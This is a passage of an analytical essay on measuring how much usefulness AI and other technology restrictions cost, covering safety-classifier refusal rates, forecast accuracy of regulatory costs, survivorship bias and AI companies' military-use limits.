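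Huang was lobbying to loosen the controls, which gave him a reason to choose a high number. He was also speaking to shareholders, who can sue over misleading statements, but a condition such as "if we could sell competitive products" makes an estimate hard to disprove. His estimate is best treated as a ceiling on the revenue Nvidia gave up in 2025. The lost profit would be smaller, as it was for H20s that Nvidia hadn't yet made.

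### ChatGPT's mental-health limits

Developers rarely admit that a restriction has made their product worse. Sam Altman did in a post on X on 14 October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems.

Unlike Rao's declaration, Altman's statement describes a loss to users, so it is direct evidence that the limits made ChatGPT less useful. But he was announcing that OpenAI would relax them, which gave him a reason to stress how annoying they had been. He also didn't say how many users were affected. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so "many" could mean 1% of them (8 million people) or half.

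OpenAI carried out only part of the plan. Altman had promised a version with more personality within weeks, and in November the company released GPT-5.1, which was warmer by default and let users choose among several styles. In the same post, he promised erotica for verified adults, but OpenAI later put this "adult mode" on hold. The rule against erotica was still in place the following September, so it would have been wrong to record it as dropped based on Altman's announcement.

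## How the cost changes while a restriction stays in force

The usefulness lost to a restriction can fall after adoption because the developer makes a filter more accurate, or rise because the model behind the filter gets better at the forbidden task. A restriction that takes away little usefulness today may therefore have taken away a lot when the developer adopted it. Anyone who looks only at today's figure will conclude that the loss was always small, and will overlook a company that kept a rule despite a large loss until it found a way to reduce it.

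An analyst can reconstruct the cost at adoption from documents of that time:

1. Find the date on which users first met the restriction, which may be months after the developer first described it.
2. Collect the papers, launch posts and system cards that the developer published around that date.
3. Write down what each figure counts, and on which model and traffic.
4. Look in later documents for comparisons with the old system, and work backwards from them.

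The last step is useful because companies speak more freely about a system's faults once they have replaced it.

### The same filter, a year later

Anthropic has published refusal rates for several versions of its constitutional classifiers, which are filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains them on examples that a model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first tested a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. An improved version for the same weapons wrongly refused about 1.74%. A third version, for chemical weapons only, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, and needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone.

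*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successors. The table shows how much computing each system uses relative to the "last-generation" system, the paper's starting point.

| System | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation, with separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
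| Small filter first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe is a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while it writes, so running it takes almost no extra computation. It checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger filter. Updating that filter and the software around it had already cut its cost from 150 to about 50. 5.5% of 50 is 2.75, not far from the 3.5 in the table.

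Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals of harmless queries were 87% lower than in the original system, at 0.05% instead of 0.38%. That comparison exaggerates the improvement because Sharma and colleagues counted conversations for the original system, while Cunningham and colleagues counted queries for the new one. A conversation with several queries has several chances of a refusal. The two systems also covered different weapons and used different thresholds for blocking. Within Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper, refusals fell 32%, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

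The final change in the table increased refusals from 0.036% to 0.050% while cutting the computing cost by 87%. On a chatbot with 10 million requests a day, the increase would mean 1,400 more refusals daily. The total cost still fell because Anthropic saved money, although users lost slightly more.

None of these figures is for May 2025, when Anthropic began using the classifiers with Claude Opus 4, but we can estimate the refusal rate then. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, in which the company said false positives were a tenth as common as when it first described the classifiers and half as common as in May. If the first description means the 0.38% figure, the rate was about 0.038% at the announcement and 0.076% in May. Those numbers almost match the first two rows of the table, so the refusal rate at adoption was probably between 0.07% and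 0.08%.

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing power Opus 4 uses. If 3.5 on the table's scale corresponds to 1%, the last-generation system would have added about 29%. "Roughly 1%" could mean 0.7% or 1.4%, so the last-generation figure could range from 20% to 40%.

Suppose the invented chatbot with $500 million in revenue spends $200 million a year on computing, and its users again recover 60% of refused answers worth $0.40 each. With the last-generation filter, refusals would cost users about $0.4 million a year and the extra computing would cost at least $40 million, or 8% of revenue. With the final system, refusals would cost $0.3 million and the extra computing $2 million, together about 0.5% of revenue. By the 1% threshold, the restriction would be "costly then cheap", though an analyst who counted only refusals would have called it cheap on both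 dates.

The researchers' descriptions are less helpful than their numbers. Sharma and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their classifiers "maintain deployment viability". A year later, Cunningham and colleagues cited the same refusal rate and computing overhead and wrote that these had "limited the deployment viability" of that system.

### Exempting the users who lose most

Sharma and colleagues noted that wrong refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. In tests for *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 37.6% of harmless biological sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined only 6.6%. Opus 4.8 still declined 76.4% of the toxins, compared with Sonnet 5's 82.8%, so better targeting can avoid most wrong refusals with a fairly small loss of caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined no sequences of either kind,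 so its results don't show how precise a restriction can be.

Developers can also apply different restrictions to different users. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and Fable 5.1 to everyone else, and OpenAI gives approved users wider access to its models' cybersecurity abilities. If the virologists who lose most from a biology filter can get a version without it, the total loss falls even though the public filter hasn't changed.

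But part of that fall comes from lifting the restriction for the people who most wanted it lifted. A company that exempts every customer who badly wants a forbidden use, and keeps the rule for customers who barely notice it, hasn't shown that it can keep a restriction that makes its product much less useful. An estimate should record the rule as dropped for the vetted users, and count both the loss to everyone else and the time people spend applying for exemptions.

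If developers published usage data for pairs like Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, that data would be better evidence than comparisons between rival chatbots. If the prices and other features also match, any difference in how much people use the two must come from the safeguards or from who the users are.

Anthropic could run a sample of Mythos 5.1 requests through Fable 5.1's filters without blocking anything, much as Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system on live traffic. The share that the filters would have stopped directly measures affected uses among vetted users. Anthropic could also use difference-in-differences to estimate how much people's use grows when they gain access, with applicants who are still waiting as the comparison group.

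The effort people put into applying for access, like the price of a loophole, gives a lower bound on what they expect the access to be worth. A researcher who values her time at $80 an hour and knowingly spends five hours on an application presumably expects the access to be worth at least $400 to her.

People who apply for access want the forbidden uses more than other people do, so multiplying their average gain by the number of Fable 5.1 users would greatly overstate the total loss. The data would also leave out people who need access but can't pass the vetting, such as an independent researcher with no institution to vouch for her.

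### When the forbidden use becomes more valuable

A refusal takes away only what the model could have done, so a rule against a task that the model can't do costs users nothing. Suppose a biologist would pay $1,000 for a working enzyme design, can easily tell whether a design works, and asks a chatbot that refuses all such requests. If the model would have succeeded 1% of the time, the refusal costs her about $10 on average. If a later model would succeed half the time, the same refusal costs her about $500, which is 50 times as much even though the rule hasn't changed.

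If blocked answers become more valuable, users can lose more overall even as better engineering reduces refusals. In Anthropic's headline comparison, refusals fell by a factor of 7.6. Even if we accept that figure, users' total loss would rise by about a third if each blocked answer became ten times as valuable over the same period.

More capable models can also lead developers to add safeguards. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor design, OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers have it use tools, and says this takes significant computing power. Anthropic's Fable 5 launched with broader filters than the company's weaker models have. In such cases the restriction has grown, and an analyst should treat the added part as a new restriction with its own adoption date. Otherwise the old restriction would appear to reduce usefulness more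 than it did before.

The net cost may rise more slowly than the gross cost, because the weaker models that users can turn to after a refusal also improve.

Developers could measure how the cost changes with "helpful-only" models, which they train to be helpful but don't train to refuse harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues used one to write training examples for their classifiers. A developer could keep a fixed sample of refused requests, have each new generation's helpful-only model answer them in a secure setting, and ask experts what each answer would be worth to an honest user. The developer could then track the gross cost of the same rule over time. The sample would miss requests that nobody had thought of making when it was drawn up, and those could be the most valuable.

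### Restrictions that prevent learning

A restriction may look cheap because it has kept the forbidden technology from improving. Many products become cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. If the cost falls by a fraction r each time total production doubles, then after n doublings:

**cost per unit = starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ**

Suppose a new technology starts at $100 a unit, its cost falls by 20% each time total production doubles, and an established rival costs $60. After three doublings, the new technology would cost $51.20 and save buyers $8.80 a unit. If a government bans it at the start, its cost stays at $100, and an analyst who compares $100 with $60 will conclude that the ban costs buyers nothing. The actual loss is somewhat less than $8.80 on every later unit, because somebody would have had to pay for the expensive early ones.

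AI Impacts thinks something like this happened to nuclear power. At first, the cost per kilowatt fell by a steady fraction with each doubling of capacity. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and discouraged small design experiments, so engineers learned more slowly how to build plants cheaply and safely. Nuclear power remains uncompetitive in many places. This weakens the argument by Barnett and his co-authors that nuclear energy was easy to restrict because other fuels cost nearly the same, since the restrictions may be part of the reason the costs were so close.

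Lost learning can't be the whole explanation, however, because it would stop costs from falling but wouldn't make them rise. AI Impacts also says that safety oversight made plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build, so much of nuclear power's disadvantage could come directly from what the rules require. An analyst could try to separate the two effects by comparing the United States with France, where building plants is more acceptable.

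The AI Impacts summary calls it "very uncertain" how far limits on deployment would hold back the development of dangerous AI, which may need little deployment. The effect probably differs between restrictions. Engineers barred from building a reactor have no similar work to practise on. But a chatbot barred from writing erotica still gets better at dialogue and plot by writing other fiction, so OpenAI could probably offer good erotica soon after lifting the rule.

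The nuclear case is a better guide to uses that people have to learn through practice. If a country forbids AI systems to prescribe drugs, a model may still learn pharmacology from textbooks, but nobody finds out how patients respond to its prescriptions, and insurers don't learn to price the risk. Twenty years later, the ban could look harmless because there is still no safe, proven system.

Export controls may redirect learning instead of stopping it. Nvidia can keep improving its chips by selling them elsewhere, while Chinese chip makers learn from serving the customers Nvidia lost. As Chinese chips improve, the annual loss to Chinese users should shrink, but Nvidia may not win those customers back when the controls end.

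One test is to see what happens when a restriction ends. If the newly permitted product is good at once, the restriction probably prevented little learning. If it starts poor and improves quickly with use, earlier estimates of the cost were too low. A restriction still in force can't be tested this way, although a company or country that never adopted it can provide a comparison.

### Predicted and actual costs of regulation

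Documents from the time of adoption often contain forecasts instead of measurements, so we need to know how accurate such forecasts usually are. In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared regulators' predictions for 28 environmental and workplace safety rules with later assessments of the same rules. The regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three.

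The researchers explain their method in a working paper on 25 rules, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999). They counted a prediction as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or within the regulator's own margin of error. They give several reasons for the overestimates:

- Engineers found cheaper methods that regulators hadn't foreseen. Regulators expected equipment for removing sulphur dioxide from power-station smoke to catch 80% to 85% of it, and it typically caught about 95%.
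- Some rules achieved less than planned. Steel companies spent far less than predicted on a rule for coke ovens, largely because many of them didn't fully comply.
- Regulators softened rules late in the process without updating the estimates.
- Some estimates were upper limits, because an agency that expects a lawsuit would rather predict too much than too little.
- Companies complained about estimates that were too low, and nobody had much reason to complain about those that were too high.

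People also adapt to restrictions. According to one forecast, a limit on a chemical residue in beef would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. After the farmers changed their practices, they had to destroy three.

Rules that achieved less than planned are the most relevant to kept restrictions. For rules by the two main US agencies, regulators overestimated the cost per unit of pollution reduced about as often as they underestimated it. Much of the error in total cost therefore came from misjudging how much the rules would achieve. An AI filter could likewise reduce usefulness less than predicted because it blocks less than its designers intended. In that case the restriction was partly dropped, so the small loss doesn't show that people can keep a strict restriction without losing much usefulness.

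Delay can also lower the cost that researchers later measure. When an industry protests and the government postpones a rule, engineers have time to find cheaper ways to comply, and the first estimate then looks like scaremongering even if it was right at the time. Estimates for phasing out CFCs, refrigerants and solvents that damage the ozone layer, fit this pattern. A 1986 estimate was too high, but one from 1988, after two years of intense work on substitutes, was roughly accurate. Similarly, Anthropic adopted its classifiers after cutting refusals from 44% to below 0.1%, so the adoption is no evidence that it would have accepted the prototype's refusal rate.

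Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, argues that counting how many cost estimates were too high doesn't show that the estimates were biased. Suppose nine rules cost $50 million each and a tenth costs $550 million, and nobody can tell in advance which rule will be the expensive one. The average is $100 million, so that is the unbiased forecast for every rule, even though it is too high for nine of the ten.

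Averaging the ratio of predicted to actual cost has a similar flaw. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, a forecast of $100 million is correct on average. But the two ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33, so the forecast looks a third too high.

Simpson used a different test on the 18 rules for which he could find usable figures, and he couldn't rule out that the predictions were right on average. With so few rules, the test could easily have missed a bias. He also reports a 2005 government review of 40 rules, which found that regulators had overestimated the costs of 16, underestimated 12 and got 12 about right. That review reused some of Harrington and colleagues' cases. Simpson concludes that the main problem with the estimates may be inaccuracy rather than bias.

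Forecasts by the regulated industry are worse. Simpson describes a study of 12 rules in which 11 of the industry estimates were more than double the later cost. AI companies' predictions of what a rule will cost them probably deserve similar suspicion, but halving every prediction would be a mistake, because the 12 rules weren't a random sample and none concerned AI.

A wrong forecast can still be good evidence about the people who believed it. If a company expects a rule to cost 10% of its revenue and adopts it anyway, it is willing to risk that much, even if the rule later costs only 0.5%. To find out whether it would keep paying 10% year after year, we need a case in which the measured cost stayed that high.

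## Survivorship bias in surveys of restrictions that lasted

Surveys of restraint usually leave out the restrictions that people dropped, so they are a limited source for finding a rule that lasted despite significantly reducing usefulness for years. Drawing conclusions only from the restrictions that lasted, an error called survivorship bias, can mislead us about how often such rules last and how many of the lasting restrictions significantly reduced usefulness in the first place.

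### Three technologies that people held back

The research group AI Impacts, which studied geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials, looks for what it calls resisted technological temptations, cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because it would harm others. The table combines the orders of magnitude in its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* with its estimates of what a single party stood to gain.

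| Technology | Value forgone | Gain to a single party |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
| Nuclear power | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Part of the savings on electricity |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives for COVID-19 | Billions of dollars for Pfizer or Moderna |

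The geoengineering figure is for spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) took the worldwide benefit to be most of the damage that climate change would otherwise do. It based its estimate for a single country on existing climate policies. Some large countries spend tens of billions of dollars a year on these policies and expect net gains of tens of billions more. This suggested that geoengineering would be worth roughly $10 billion a year to one of those countries, which is between a hundredth and a thousandth of the worldwide benefit.

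Most of the temptation to use geoengineering is also still to come. The technology would work within months or years, and AI Impacts isn't surprised that nobody has used it yet, because the damage from warming isn't very high so far. The case is better evidence about restraint in research than in use. Since 2010 scientists have tried to run two outdoor experiments, but neither went ahead, largely because environmental groups and most climate scientists opposed them.

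For nuclear power, the group's country-by-country study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), includes an explicit calculation. The United States uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a year. With lighter regulation, nuclear power might cost $20 per MWh less than coal. If a fifth of all generation switched from coal to nuclear, the saving would be:

**4 billion MWh × 20% × $20 = $16 billion a year**

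This is 4% of what Americans spend on electricity and is above the range in the table. The result depends on which fuel nuclear power replaces. Coal had fallen to 20% of American generation by 2022, so the calculation assumes that nuclear plants replace every remaining coal plant. If they replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero, and they would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year instead of about 20,000.

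The estimate for Germany is more solid because it comes from plants the government actually closed. Shutting half of the country's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused $1.8 billion of climate damage and 1,100 early deaths a year, but it avoided $0.2 billion a year in waste and accident risk. The Italian figure of €1.8 billion a year is weaker because AI Impacts derived it from a claim by a government that wanted to build reactors and so had a reason to exaggerate what Italy had lost without them.

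A challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, takes about two months. The ordinary final trials of the COVID-19 vaccines took four months. AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023) uses an outside estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion over 25 months. Ending it two months sooner would have saved 2/25 of that, or $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion, and about 100,000 lives. Multiplying the dollar savings by four gives a rough figure for the world.

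The same page has another estimate of the deaths. About 10,000 fewer Americans died per month in the second year of the pandemic, when vaccines were available, than in the first. At that rate, two months would have saved only 20,000 lives. AI Impacts considers both figures underestimates, but they differ by a factor of five.

Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by selling a vaccine two months earlier, but neither could approve a challenge trial. Ethics committees made that decision, and they get little of the credit when a trial succeeds and the blame when one goes wrong. AI Impacts says its "biggest reason for doubt" about its cases is that it's unclear who could have captured the value. The trials suggest that a costly restriction can be kept by giving the decision to people who gain nothing from lifting it. They are much weaker evidence about a company that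 writes its own rules and loses the revenue itself.

None of the three cases helps us estimate how often restraint lasts. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers find possible cases by brainstorming, asking others and reading, and then choose a promising one to study. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it would probably miss a technology that people resisted for five years and then adopted.

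### A list of 160 candidates

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has compiled a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, held back or abandoned a technology. He says that many need much further analysis and that his ratings of how strong the restraint was are subjective.

The electric car shows why each case needs checking. In the 1900s, it competed on equal terms with the petrol car in the United States. In an essay introducing his project, Maas attributed its decline to culture, saying that buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring.

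One reader objected that electric cars more plausibly lost because of poor batteries. Another replied that the two explanations are hard to separate. Electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter trips and didn't need cranking by hand, this reader said, and if more people had bought them, investors might have paid for better batteries. The first reader answered that the energy batteries store for their size or weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020, and asked for comparable numbers for the cultural explanation.

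The objection seems right about most buyers. Someone who wanted to drive between towns had good reason to choose petrol, regardless of what other people thought of it. If so, people gave up little by abandoning electric cars, and the case isn't an example of restraint that sacrificed much usefulness. It isn't much of a restriction either, since buyers were free to choose. But we can't infer from progress in batteries after 1990 what heavy investment in 1910 would have achieved, so the cultural explanation could still be partly right.

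### How few survivors are costly

A hypothetical example shows what happens when a survey includes only restrictions that lasted. Suppose companies and governments adopt 100 restrictions, 50 that greatly reduce usefulness and 50 that reduce it only slightly. Some years later, 10% of the first group and 80% of the second are still in force. A researcher then tests each remaining restriction with a method that correctly flags 90% of those that greatly reduce usefulness but also wrongly flags 15% of the others.

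| | Costly | Cheap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Still in force | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Still in force and flagged as costly | 4.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

Half of the original restrictions were costly, but only 5 of the 45 survivors (11%) are. The researcher reports between ten and eleven survivors as costly, and only 43% of those are (4.5 ÷ 10.5). Most of the reports are false alarms because survivors that aren't costly outnumber costly ones by eight to one, not because the method is bad.

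If the researcher had applied the same method to all 100 restrictions when companies and governments adopted them, it would have flagged 45 of those that made AI much less useful and 7.5 of those that did not. About 86% of the flags would have been correct.

Testing early doesn't remove the error completely. Of the 52.5 restrictions flagged at adoption as greatly reducing usefulness, 10.5 would survive, so such restrictions would seem to last 20% of the time when the true rate is 10%. The apparent rate is too high because the researcher wrongly flagged some restrictions that reduce usefulness only slightly, and these survive more often.

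A researcher who knows the method's error rates can correct for them:

**costly survivors = (flagged − false-alarm rate × all survivors) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

Here the correction is (10.5 − 0.15 × 45) ÷ (0.90 − 0.15), which gives the right answer of 5. But the result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the real rate were 23.3% instead of 15%, false alarms alone would account for all 10.5 flags, and there might be no surviving restrictions that greatly reduce usefulness. Nobody has measured the false-alarm rate of the methods for estimating how much usefulness is lost to AI restrictions, so a survey that finds a handful of surviving restrictions with large losses among dozens with small ones hasn't yet shown that any with large losses exist.

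### Why the most dramatic cases are the least reliable

People who argue that restrictions can last even when they make an AI much less useful naturally cite the case with the largest estimated loss, but that estimate is also the most likely to be too high.

Suppose the five costly restrictions that lasted each cost 3% of revenue and the 40 cheap ones each cost 0.5%. Suppose also that each estimate is equally likely to be a third of the true figure, exactly right or three times too high. The estimates will then be 1%, 3% or 9% for the costly restrictions and 0.17%, 0.5% or 1.5% for the cheap ones. There is an 87% chance that at least one estimate is 9%. Anyone looking for a striking example will choose a 9% estimate, which is three times the true figure.

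The bias arises even though the method is as likely to underestimate the loss of usefulness by a factor of three as to overestimate it by the same factor. An estimate reaches the top of the list partly because the true loss is large and partly because the error happened to be upward, so choosing the top estimate selects for overestimates. The bias is stronger when the estimates are rougher, and most estimates of this kind are very rough.

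Besides its two-month estimate for challenge trials, AI Impacts considers a plan in which researchers would have skipped the preparations and exposed volunteers directly to people who were ill. That might have saved six months and tripled the benefit to the United States, to between $2.4 trillion and $5.3 trillion. AI Impacts calls this estimate very speculative, partly because factories might not have been able to make the vaccine any sooner. A writer who wanted the strongest example of restraint could quote the larger range and leave out the warning.

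A second estimate by a different method is a good check on a dramatic case, provided the researcher chooses the case before seeing that estimate. If luck inflated the first estimate, the second will usually be lower. The second estimate won't correct a mistake that both methods share, such as a wrong assumption about how quickly factories could have made a vaccine.

### Restraint that nobody recorded

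Maas started his list to work out why people hadn't pursued these technologies, and he suspects such lists are too short. He argues that we remember the dangerous weapons states built but mostly forget the ones they considered and didn't build. We may also misread the cases we do know about. If a government gives up a promising weapon because of the risk, people may later assume that the weapon would never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. Both mistakes would make restraint seem rarer than it is. He accepts that in some cases people stopped because they thought a technology was unworkable or too expensive.

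Some evidence suggests that early decisions to abandon AI systems leave few records, since a project that ends while a team is still collecting data doesn't usually make the news. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies for systems that an organization had abandoned. They found 91, or less than 5% of the entries, and organizations had already released 77 of those systems. They also surveyed people who work on AI, and the 28 usable responses included 12 abandoned systems, many of which never reached users.

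The same study gives a reason to doubt that most of the missing cases are examples of restraint. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 cases in the database, but they came up in only 3 of the 17 cases in the survey (the 12 abandoned systems and five more that respondents thought their organizations should have abandoned). Development problems, such as missing data or poor performance, came up in 14. If the survey is typical, most unrecorded projects ended for ordinary reasons, and it would be a mistake to count them as restraint. The survey was small and relied on volunteers, so this is only weak evidence.

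Some recorded restrictions are also temporary or partial. Chappidi and Singh excluded many database entries because the organization had later brought the system back or had stopped it in only one place. For example, Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. A survey that relied on the first news report would have counted these cases as restrictions that lasted.

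A list can make restraint look too common or too rare, depending on which cases are missing. If records exist for 30 costly restrictions and 10 of them lasted, the apparent survival rate is 33%. The true rate would be 67% (40 out of 60) if another 30 lasted without leaving a record, or 17% (10 out of 60) if another 30 disappeared without leaving one.

Published rules are probably more prone to survivorship bias than private decisions. A company's current usage policy is easy to find, but a prohibition it deleted two years ago appears only in archived copies and old news stories, so anyone who starts from today's policies will miss it. Surveys are more likely to undercount private decisions made before a product exists. If an AI company decides not to build a feature because it seems dangerous, outsiders may never learn that the feature was possible. Secret military programmes are similar,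 except that historians sometimes get to read the files decades later.

Disputes about AI restrictions usually concern rules that users can see, such as refusals and contract terms, and survivorship bias is the bigger worry for those rules. Unrecorded decisions to hold back also can't yet serve as counterexamples to the claim that every restriction is dropped for the sake of usefulness, because nobody can estimate how much usefulness was lost through a decision they don't know about.

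### Sampling restrictions fairly

In political science, *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) showed that choosing cases by their outcome can create a pattern that isn't there. Many scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, five fast-growing economies whose governments tightly controlled labour unions, and concluded that repressing labour helped growth. When Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries for repression, the apparent relationship disappeared, because slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often.

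A survey of only the restrictions that lasted can mislead us about why they lasted. Suppose every surviving AI restriction had a senior executive who defended it. We might conclude that having such a defender makes a restriction last, but the restrictions that companies dropped may have had defenders too. Geddes thinks studies of cases chosen by outcome are useful for finding possible causes. To test those causes, we also need to study the restrictions that companies dropped.

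The best way to avoid survivorship bias is to start with all the restrictions that were adopted, including those later dropped. A researcher could use archived copies of the ten largest AI developers' websites to list every usage rule they had published by 1 January 2024, then find out what happened to each one. If there were too many rules to study, the researcher could pick some at random.

A complete list of the restrictions in force today still leaves out those that were dropped, even though nobody has picked out the interesting ones. *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, by Waldner and Smith, describes the same problem in datasets of all existing countries. These datasets leave out territories that never became independent or didn't stay independent, and on the Arabian Peninsula oil helped determine which ones did. The omission makes oil seem to keep autocrats in power, but the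 effect is negligible after correcting for the bias.

Something similar could happen with restrictions. Suppose half of all restrictions that greatly reduce usefulness have strong political backing, as do half of those that reduce it only slightly. Every mild restriction lasts, but a severe one lasts only if it has strong backing. Among the survivors, all of the severe restrictions have strong backing, compared with half of the mild ones. Because the severe restrictions without strong backing are missing, severe restrictions would seem to attract support. A company that kept a severe restriction and went bankrupt would be missing too.

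To avoid circular reasoning, the researcher should also estimate how much each restriction reduced usefulness before learning what happened to it. One person could collect documents from the time of adoption and remove the company's name and any mention of later events. A second person could then make the estimate from those documents alone. This won't work for famous cases, which the second person would recognize, so it's better to include plenty of obscure ones.

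A restriction that is still in force may be lifted later. Geddes describes a study of inflation in Chile that ended in 1961, when the rate had fallen to 10% from 33% two years earlier. In it, Albert Hirschman argued that countries eventually control inflation as the groups competing for income learn that competing is futile. Later figures didn't support this, and the two low years at the end turned out to be exceptional.

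Medical researchers have a standard way to handle unfinished cases, which Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain with data on cancer patients. If a patient joined a study a year before it ended and is still alive, we know only that she survived for at least a year. Her survival time is "censored". Researchers include her in the calculation for the year in which they observed her and make no assumption about what happened afterwards. The usual method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, updates the surviving share whenever someone dies. For restrictions, the update happens whenever someone drops one:

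**new share in force = old share × (1 − number dropped ÷ number still under observation)**

The table follows ten invented restrictions of different ages, counting the time from each one's own adoption.

| Time since adoption | Event | Under observation just before | Estimated share still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 dropped | 10 | 90% |
| 1½ years | 3 censored, because they are only this old today | 9 | 90% |
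| 2 years | 2 dropped | 6 | 60% |
| 3 years | 1 censored | 4 | 60% |
| 4 years | 1 dropped | 3 | 40% |

Six of the ten restrictions are still in force, so a simple count gives a survival rate of 60%. But four of those six are less than four years old, and the estimated chance that a restriction lasts more than four years is 40%.

*Survival analysis part I* notes in its abstract that the method assumes censored patients have the same prospects as those researchers continue to follow. This assumption is reasonable if a restriction is censored only because it is new. It is less reasonable if a company stops publishing its rules, since the company may have stopped because it is about to change them. New restrictions may also differ from old ones, for instance because companies have learned to write rules that annoy fewer customers.

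The last remedy is to compare restrictions that are about equally broad, cover similar products and have faced pressure for similar lengths of time. A ban on all military use, for example, costs a company far more than a ban on one kind of weapon, so it would be misleading to treat them as two examples of the same rule. If the restrictions in a sample differ in these ways, the researcher should analyse them in separate groups.

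### Three companies' limits on military use

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all limited military uses of their AI. A survey of restrictions still in force would probably include only Anthropic's, while a list that records restrictions when they are adopted includes all three.

| Company | Original limit | In force by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | June 2018 | Dropped in February 2025 |
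| OpenAI | No military use | 2023 | Relaxed in January 2024, with a ban on developing weapons still in place |
| Anthropic | Several limits on military customers | 2024 | Most dropped after autumn 2025, two kept |

Counted by company, one of the three limits has lasted, and only in part. Counting each prohibition separately would give a different result, because Anthropic gave up most of its limits. The two it kept, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, are narrow. OpenAI claims that its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon contains the same two. If it does, those are new restrictions with their own adoption date, and they don't show that the old ban survived.

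The three original limits weren't equally broad either. OpenAI's limit ruled out every military customer, while Anthropic had military customers from 2024. The table doesn't show that Anthropic was more determined than OpenAI, because OpenAI may have been giving up more business.

We also lack comparable cost estimates. By Anthropic's own figures, the Pentagon business it stood to lose was only just above the threshold for a costly restriction. For Google and OpenAI, we would need to know which defence contracts they could have won when they adopted their limits, and what share of their revenue those contracts would have been. If the share was tiny, the two companies dropped cheap restrictions, which would hardly support the claim that companies drop costly ones to regain usefulness.

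A survey can also count a restriction as lasting shortly before it is dropped. Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months. A 2024 survey could have presented it as having withstood commercial pressure for years, and would have been out of date within months. Anthropic's two limits have been under direct pressure only since autumn 2025, so we should treat them as censored observations, meaning that we don't yet know how long they will last.

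The cases aren't independent, although the Kaplan–Meier method assumes they are. Once Google and OpenAI had loosened their limits, the Pentagon had more alternatives to Claude, which made it easier to drop Anthropic and increased Anthropic's losses from holding out. The same event may have weakened one restriction and made another more impressive.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic also restricted itself in 2023, when it pledged to pause the development of more powerful models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. It dropped the pledge in a new version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, three days before the Pentagon's deadline. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

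Within a week, the company gave up one restriction because of competition and kept two others at considerable expense. Anyone who cites its military limits as proof that AI companies can resist commercial pressure should also mention the pause pledge. A survey written in January 2026 would have counted all three restrictions as kept.

The pledge belongs in a different group from the military limits. It governed what Anthropic could develop, and it would have affected customers only by delaying a better model. It also took effect only under a certain condition, so its expected cost was the chance of a pause multiplied by the loss a pause would cause. If a pause would have cost Anthropic a tenth of a year's revenue (an invented figure), the pledge would count as costly only when the chance of a pause was above 10% a year. Anthropic may have thought that this chance, and therefore the pledge's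 expected cost, was rising as its models became more capable.

### How much a few cases can show

With one survival in three cases, the 95% confidence interval for the survival rate runs from about 1% to 91%, even if we treat the companies as a random sample, which they aren't. Adding the pause pledge as a fourth case would narrow the interval only to between 1% and 81%. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether most costly restrictions are dropped.

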